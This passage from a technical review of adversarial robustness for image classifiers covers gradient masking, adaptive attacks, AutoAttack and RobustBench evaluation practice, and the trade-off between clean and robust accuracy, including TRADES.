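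Gowal and colleagues turned this into an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs a separate search for each wrong class and counts a success with any of them. It is still an untargeted attack, because the order of the two maximisations makes no difference to the answer:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t-z_y)\;=\;\max_{t\neq y}\ \max_{\delta}\,(z_t-z_y).$$

The order does affect gradient ascent. If the network is linear within the allowed set and that set is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), each difference $z_t-z_y$ has no false peaks, so gradient ascent finds its maximum. But the highest of several such differences can have false peaks, as the example shows. Gowal and colleagues prove that under these conditions one search per wrong class always finds the worst allowed change.

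They also generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. When an adversarial example existed, two ordinary searches found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% if just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. The ordinary search thus does worse when fewer wrong classes are within reach, and one would expect a good classifier to have fewer within reach.

Real networks are not linear, but adversarial training tends to make them nearly linear around each image. Several groups have compared the two kinds of search on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) compared them while testing a training method that penalises departures from linearity. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) compared them on networks trained with additional unlabelled images. TRADES, which appears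 twice in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Network | Tested by | One untargeted search | Every wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | Gowal and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, published network | Gowal and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Adversarial training | Qin and colleagues | 52.34% | 46.89% |
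| TRADES, retrained | Qin and colleagues | 51.76% | 50.84% |
| Training with unlabelled images | *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* | 61.10% | 56.30% |

The "one untargeted search" figures include many random restarts. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training did slightly better than TRADES under the untargeted search, but about four points worse when they targeted every class.

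Extra computation does not explain the difference, because Gowal and colleagues gave both methods the same number of gradient steps. For the network trained with unlabelled images, targeting each class took 36,000 steps per image (200 steps from each of 20 starting points, for each of nine classes). An ordinary search found fewer errors even with 100,000 steps per image, spread over 1,000 starting points.

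On ImageNet, 999 searches per image would take a lot of computation, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting just the top two worked better than the ordinary search on all three networks they tested. Two of these networks came from the same group and differed mainly in that one had extra layers for removing noise. That network looked more robust under the ordinary search, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. The developers of the network with the extra layers had shown that it was stronger against random targets, which suggests that attacks could reach fewer wrong classes on it. An ordinary search misses the most errors when few wrong classes can be reached.

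MultiTargeted's advantage disappears when a network is far from linear. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the ordinary search reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43% with the same number of steps, because using many starting points mattered more than the choice of loss. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of search.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compare 18 networks using robust accuracies from the RobustBench leaderboard, and stress that these are measured with untargeted attacks. An accuracy measured with random targets, such as the 27.9% for ALP, is not comparable with the leaderboard's accuracies, even at the same budget and on the same dataset.

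## 2018 to 2024: why evaluations overstated robustness and how the errors are caught

A robustness check can meet all four requirements and still be badly wrong if its search for adversarial examples is too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.52%. One gradient attack, using the ordinary training loss, left its accuracy at 89.48%. Another, with the same budget of 8/255 but a different loss, reduced it to zero. Both attacks met the requirements, since they varied only the input, used nothing from outside, left clean accuracy unchanged and counted every wrong class as an error. A tester who ran only the first would have reported far more robustness than any known network has.

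Defensive distillation and Adversarial Logit Pairing had also looked robust because the attacks used to test them failed to find adversarial examples that existed. From 2018 on, researchers worked out why such attacks fail and how testers can detect the failure.

### Three forms of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. It can arise by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes it unavoidable and described three forms of it.

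Shattered gradients occur when a defence is numerically unstable or contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice may point the wrong way for the next.

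Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop that tries to remove the perturbation. The chain's gradient is the product of its steps' derivatives. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, about $10^{-15}$ of it remains. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million.

### The matching remedies

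For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step is a preprocessing function $g$ that changes the image only a little, the attacker can ignore it in the gradient, as Weng and colleagues did with Goodfellow's staircase:

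$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the answer is correct as long as the score $1-3q$ is positive, where $q$ is the rounded value. A pixel of 0.32 rounds to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.1. A tiny change to the pixel leaves $q$ at 0.3, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack never changes the pixel. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient gets −3 and raises the pixel to lower the score. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.38, which the defence rounds to 0.4, and the score falls to −0.2.

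The approximation should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the network's output, the attack failed completely against one defence and was much less effective against another.

For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices $t_i$ at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

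If the true average gradient for a pixel is 0.5 and each random choice adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single gradient has the right sign about 69% of the time, compared with about 94% for the average of ten.

Attackers can get around long chains by reparameterisation. If the defence moves every image towards a set of "natural" images, the attacker looks for a smooth function $h$ whose outputs all lie in that set, and searches over $z$ with $x=h(z)$. The defence then leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, so the attacker no longer needs a gradient through the loop.

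### What happened to the defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
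|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
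| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The original evaluations often left out a slightly stronger attack that would have worked. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random parts of the network, used a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps reduced its accuracy to zero. The random resizing paper reported 32.8% accuracy and called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". EOT made that attack practical, and its adversarial examples fooled the network ten times out of ten.

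Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only in part. It uses a generator, a network that produces images of digits, and replaces each input with the closest image the generator can make. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence searches imperfectly for the closest image, and the resulting errors made these examples fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

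Masking can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The developers had trained their network on examples from a weak attack.

### The tests in the 2019 checklist

The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 include tests that can reveal when an attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Most of these tests compare two attacks, one of which should logically do better. If that attack does worse, it must be flawed.

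Doubling the number of attack steps should not noticeably raise the success rate. If it does, the attack had not converged. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one evaluation needed a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

Any change allowed under a small perturbation budget is also allowed under a larger one, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The tester should plot accuracy against the budget, increasing the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If the curve levels off before then, the attack's search for adversarial examples is stuck.

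An unbounded attack, which puts no limit on how much the image can change, must succeed 100% of the time because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If the success rate is lower, the tester has applied the attack incorrectly.

Random search is much less efficient than a gradient attack, so a gradient attack should find an adversarial example wherever random search does. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

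An attacker with full access to a network can also run any black-box attack on it, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient attacks fail, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Some gradient-free attacks estimate the gradient from the network's output scores instead of computing it, and others use only the final label. Adversarial examples made for a similar, undefended network can test for the same problem. The thermometer paper contained this warning sign, since examples made for another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

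**The worst case for each image.** A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ is the altered image that attack $a$ produces. Suppose that one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100, and a second fools images 31 to 70. Each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they fool 70 images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

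Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every test, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, had not been through all of them. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in some known evaluation, so the list covers past mistakes better than new ones. They ask testers to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks, then design an attack that gets around it.

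### Thirteen defences re-evaluated in 2020

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether the newer evaluations were reliable, they chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They got past all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

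One of the thirteen was an ensemble, a group of networks that classify each image together. Its developers had trained the members to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that no small change would fool them all. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could reach the edge of the allowed region only by never changing direction. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit:

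| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The developers had also used several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, so those three failed together.

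The second case is a defence that masks gradients on purpose. A k-winners-take-all network passes on only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, whereas an ordinary network passes on every positive value. Even a tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the loss jump. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient does not indicate where the loss is higher.

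The developers reported 13.1% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 for an ordinarily trained version and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked both versions in 100 steps, estimating the average slope around the image from 20,000 random points at each step. The averaging smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so adding this defence had made it less effective, as thermometer encoding had.

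Another evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 for a defense that combined many small classifiers using an error-correcting code. This result was a clear warning, because that budget is enough to turn every image into the same grey. The developers took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy should have fallen much further. It stayed high because a series of exponentials and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and changing the loss reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five runs each, reduced it to below 5%.

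Some attacks failed because they maximised the wrong quantity. One defence has a detector for each class, assigns an image to the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If that score rises from 1 to 4 while the true class's score rises from 3 to 6, the loss has increased but the image is still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without fooling the system. When they instead maximised each wrong class's lead over the other classes, accuracy fell from 55% to 37% at a false positive rate of 5%.

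They did not expect to reduce that 37% much further, though they had no proof. The defence was simple, with no obvious source of gradient masking, and using more steps and restarts gained at most one percentage point.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein saw evaluations go wrong even when developers tried to follow the 2019 guidelines, and blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that works without tuning. To provide one, they built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They present it as a minimum test for new defences, so it does not conflict with the call for adaptive attacks.

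1. The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, starting at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better points. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.
2. The second is APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
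3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
4. The last is Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The loss in the second attack, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is meant to avoid the problem that made defensive distillation look robust. In its basic form it is

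$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose that the logits are 8, 5 and 2 and that the first belongs to the true class. The loss is −3/6, or −0.5. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss is −300/600, which is the same. The cross-entropy gradient, in contrast, shrinks to about $10^{-130}$.

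Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% under APGD with the DLR loss. As with distillation, dividing the logits by a constant made the ordinary attack, here PGD, much more effective.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. On 48 of 49 networks from published papers, it found lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and on 13 of those the gap was more than ten percentage points. The exception was a network that its developers had tested with 180 restarts of PGD, where the two results differed by only 0.03 points. AutoAttack also found lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences.

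Each attack fell well short of the best attack on some networks. The largest gap in accuracy was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD with the DLR loss. The attacks also succeed on different images. On one network, accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four together.

### The rules of RobustBench

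Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on AutoAttack. Because they wanted a standard test to give reliable results, they restricted the networks they would accept. As of 2021, there were three restrictions:

- The network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Without them, a tester needs gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or a remedy such as BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
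- The same input must always give the same output. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and EOT does not always solve the problem. It also changes what robust accuracy means, since an image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop on each input. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually have to design a loss by hand.

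Developers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network, so the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If accuracy is lower under another attack, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, because some randomised or looping defences could be robust. They planned to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests for such defences existed.

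AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a network that follows the rules. One entry, which used the k-winners-take-all function, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. The best of AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues recognised the stronger result from Square Attack as a sign of gradient masking listed in the 2019 checklist. They ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

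A later version of AutoAttack displays a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached.

### A differentiable front end that defeats the suite

That warning works only if Square Attack can succeed where gradient attacks fail. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a system that defeats both kinds of attack. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and put a small image-cleaning network in front of it. They then trained this front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate of around $10^{-6}$.

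The front end has none of the usual causes of masking. It is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients pass through. Yet 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, while a variant of BPDA fooled the same system almost every time. The result was the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, and with several types of classifier.

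Square Attack was partly effective against a single system of this kind, so AutoAttack's warning would probably have appeared. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such systems and picked one at random for each query. This randomness defeated black-box attacks, which rely on comparing scores from successive queries. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

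RobustBench would have rejected the ensemble because it is random, so the leaderboard did not fail here. But anyone can run AutoAttack on their own system, and Boytsov and colleagues had done so without realising that it could fail. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning, which they consider easy to miss, and recommends a version for randomised defences. That version contains only gradient attacks, which the front end resists.

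The front end is added to an existing classifier, so an evaluator who knew how the system worked would have had good reason to try BPDA. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks regardless of the system's design.

### Indicators of attack failure

Evaluators can also catch these errors by examining how an attack behaved as well as whether it succeeded. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six signs of failure that a program can check automatically and matches each with a remedy.

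| Indicator | What the program looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance of the image | Average the gradients |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
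| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself | Attack every component |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found a programming error called silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Because of this error, a tester could record an image as robust even though the program had already found an adversarial version of it.

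They applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 images for each, and then used the corresponding remedies. The table also gives results for AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, each run separately.

| Defence | Indicators in the original evaluation | Original accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
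| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on noise and number of attack steps | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
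| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The networks' accuracy was 0% and 48% respectively, and neither triggered any of the indicators. Two controls are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms. Earlier work had already shown that the original evaluations of most of the defences were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known kinds of error, but not how many unknown kinds they would miss.

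The indicators can also show that an improved attack is still too weak. After the remedies, the k-winners-take-all network kept 9% accuracy, but two indicators remained on, so a longer or smoother search might have lowered it further. Pintor and colleagues had averaged across 2,000 random points, while Tramèr and colleagues had used 20,000 and reduced their k-winners-take-all networks to 0% and 0.16% accuracy.

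The two detectors show why APGD is not always stronger with the DLR loss than with cross-entropy. Deep Neural Rejection tends to give the classes nearly equal scores on inputs unlike its training images. This makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small, and the attack stalls, while the cross-entropy version succeeds.

Only some of the remedies are easy to automate. A program can add steps to an attack or return the best image it found, but a person still has to find a suitable loss or work out how to attack every component of an unfamiliar system. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can reveal bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

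### Planted adversarial examples

Nobody knows how many adversarial examples a real network has, so the result of an evaluation can't be checked against a known answer. Carlini and colleagues had therefore advised testing new attacks on networks deliberately built to be insecure. Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed this idea into a test for any evaluation.

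For each test image, the tester keeps the defended network's inner layers and replaces its last layer with a new one that has only two classes. The tester trains the new layer to put the original image and points close to it in one class, and at least one point within the perturbation budget in the other. The modified network is then certain to have an adversarial example for that image. Any gradient masking in the inner layers remains, because those layers are unchanged. The tester runs the original attack on the modified network and records how often it succeeds.

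Suppose an attack leaves a defended network with 60% accuracy. If the same attack finds the planted adversarial example for only 40 of 100 images, many of the seemingly robust images may have adversarial examples that it missed. If it finds 99, the 60% is more credible, though the real adversarial examples could still be harder to find than the planted ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. For eleven of them, the attack used in the original evaluation failed the test, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed.

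## 2018 to 2026: the cost in clean accuracy and the use of extra training data

A defence can cause errors on ordinary inputs by retraining the network, altering the images or raising false alarms. Even an evaluation that finds every adversarial example therefore does not show whether the defence is worth using. The check itself, whether an attack or a certificate, leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce clean accuracy.

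Reporting only robust accuracy can hide a loss of clean accuracy. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with robust accuracies of 63.89% and 63.38%. Their clean accuracies are 93.69% and 87.50%, so the second network makes about twice as many errors as the first on unmodified images.

### When a loss is acceptable

Suppose an undefended network has 94% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and a defended one has 85% and 60%. If a share $q$ of inputs is adversarial, the undefended network classifies $94(1-q)$ percent of all inputs correctly and the defended one $85(1-q)+60q$ percent. These are equal when

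$$9(1-q)=60q,\qquad q=\frac{9}{69}\approx 0.13 .$$

The defended network is better overall only if attackers alter more than about 13% of inputs. If they alter 5%, the defended network gets 83.75% of inputs right and the undefended network gets 89.3%; if they alter 20%, the figures are 80% and 75.2%. In general, if a defence lowers clean accuracy by $c$ points and raises robust accuracy by $g$ points, the threshold is $c/(c+g)$.

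Attacks may be too rare to justify the loss in clean accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly see regular street signs. If robustness makes the car worse at reading them, its designer may prefer an undefended classifier.

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. With ten equally common classes, a fall from 94% to 85% could mean that accuracy fell nine points in every class, or that it fell from 94% to 4% in one class and stayed the same in the others.

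### Choosing a baseline

The size of the loss in clean accuracy depends on which undefended network is the baseline. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboards against two main kinds of baseline: the best undefended network for the dataset, and an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Points below the best undefended network | Points below a similar undefended network |
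|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The gap between a robust network and the best undefended network reflects differences in design and training as well as the accuracy lost to robustness. The comparison with similar networks is closer to the accuracy a developer gives up, but for 94 of the networks Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of an undefended version of the same one. Using only exact matches changes the gap most on CIFAR-100, where it falls from 17.47 to 13.96 points. In the most favourable result on any dataset, a robust network scored 0.40 points above its baseline.

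Whether to use a defended network can depend on which undefended network it is compared with. The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench's own undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy, which is 1.10 points higher, so the defended network is more accurate overall once more than about 1.5% of inputs are adversarial. The best undefended network in Bunzel's comparison has 99.50% clean accuracy, which raises that threshold to 7.3% if the network has no robustness.

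Bunzel recommends that every robustness paper report the gap in clean accuracy between its network and an undefended baseline. Most papers compare a new robust network only with earlier robust ones, so readers can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% is two points below the baseline or ten.

### A task in which the two goals conflict

By 2018, researchers had seen clean accuracy fall in many robust networks. Su and colleagues also attacked 18 undefended ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to their fitted curve for $\ell_\infty$ changes, cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% reduces the average change an attacker needs by about two thirds. They suggested that telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, makes a network more sensitive to small details.

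Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict may be unavoidable. They constructed a task with two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

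With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless because its noise is far larger than the 0.03 shift in its mean. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. These features then have the distribution they would have under that label, and the sign of their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has clean and robust accuracies of 95%.

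Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to one label and whose weak features point to the other. On clean data, the weak features always follow the distribution of the true label, so such an input is one of the 5% whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, it is usually one of the 95% whose strong feature is right and whose weak features the attacker has shifted. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so it must give both the same label. Using the strong feature's label lowers clean accuracy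 by at most 5 points and raises robust accuracy by up to 95 points, a ratio of 1 to 19.

The theorem holds for any amount of training data and any training method, but it does not show that classifying photographs resembles this task. To provide evidence that it might, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on image datasets of different sizes. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, but it lowered clean accuracy with the full training sets, and the drop grew with the perturbation budget.

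### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unmodified inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can move across a decision boundary. RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%. The figures are 12.9% and 43.1% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and 6.3% and 20.0% for the top network on the leaderboard. The true boundary errors could be higher, since they were measured with attacks, which can miss changes that cause errors.

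The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a conflict. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, no boundary error and a robust error of 50%. Ranking the two by robust accuracy alone would therefore favor the classifier that ignores its input. However, the attack in this example changes the point's correct label, which an attack on an image is not supposed to do.

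Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+w\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term of the TRADES loss lowers the error on clean images. The second term, which does not use the true label, penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered images, and pushes decision boundaries away from the images. Adversarial Logit Pairing also penalises differences between the two outputs, but its attack alters the image to increase the loss on a label, while TRADES looks for the change that makes the outputs differ most. TRADES starts this search from a slightly randomised copy of the image, because the difference is smallest at the image itself and the gradient there is zero.

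A larger weight $w$ gives more importance to robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a small network design, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST:

| Weight $w$ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
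| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the robustness weight from 0.1 to 1 loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy and gains 18.2 points of robust accuracy, which is worthwhile if more than about 19% of inputs are adversarial. Raising it from 1 to 5 loses 5.3 points and gains only 6.0, which is worthwhile only if more than 47% of inputs are adversarial. On MNIST, where the classes are easier to tell apart, increasing robustness barely reduces clean accuracy.

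With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. RobustBench lists the same network at 53.08% under AutoAttack, well above the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has a higher clean accuracy of 87.14%.

### Separated classes and what they prove

Yang and colleagues argued that the conflict is not inherent in real images. Both examples above depend on classes that overlap or nearly touch, so the team measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of ImageNet's classes.

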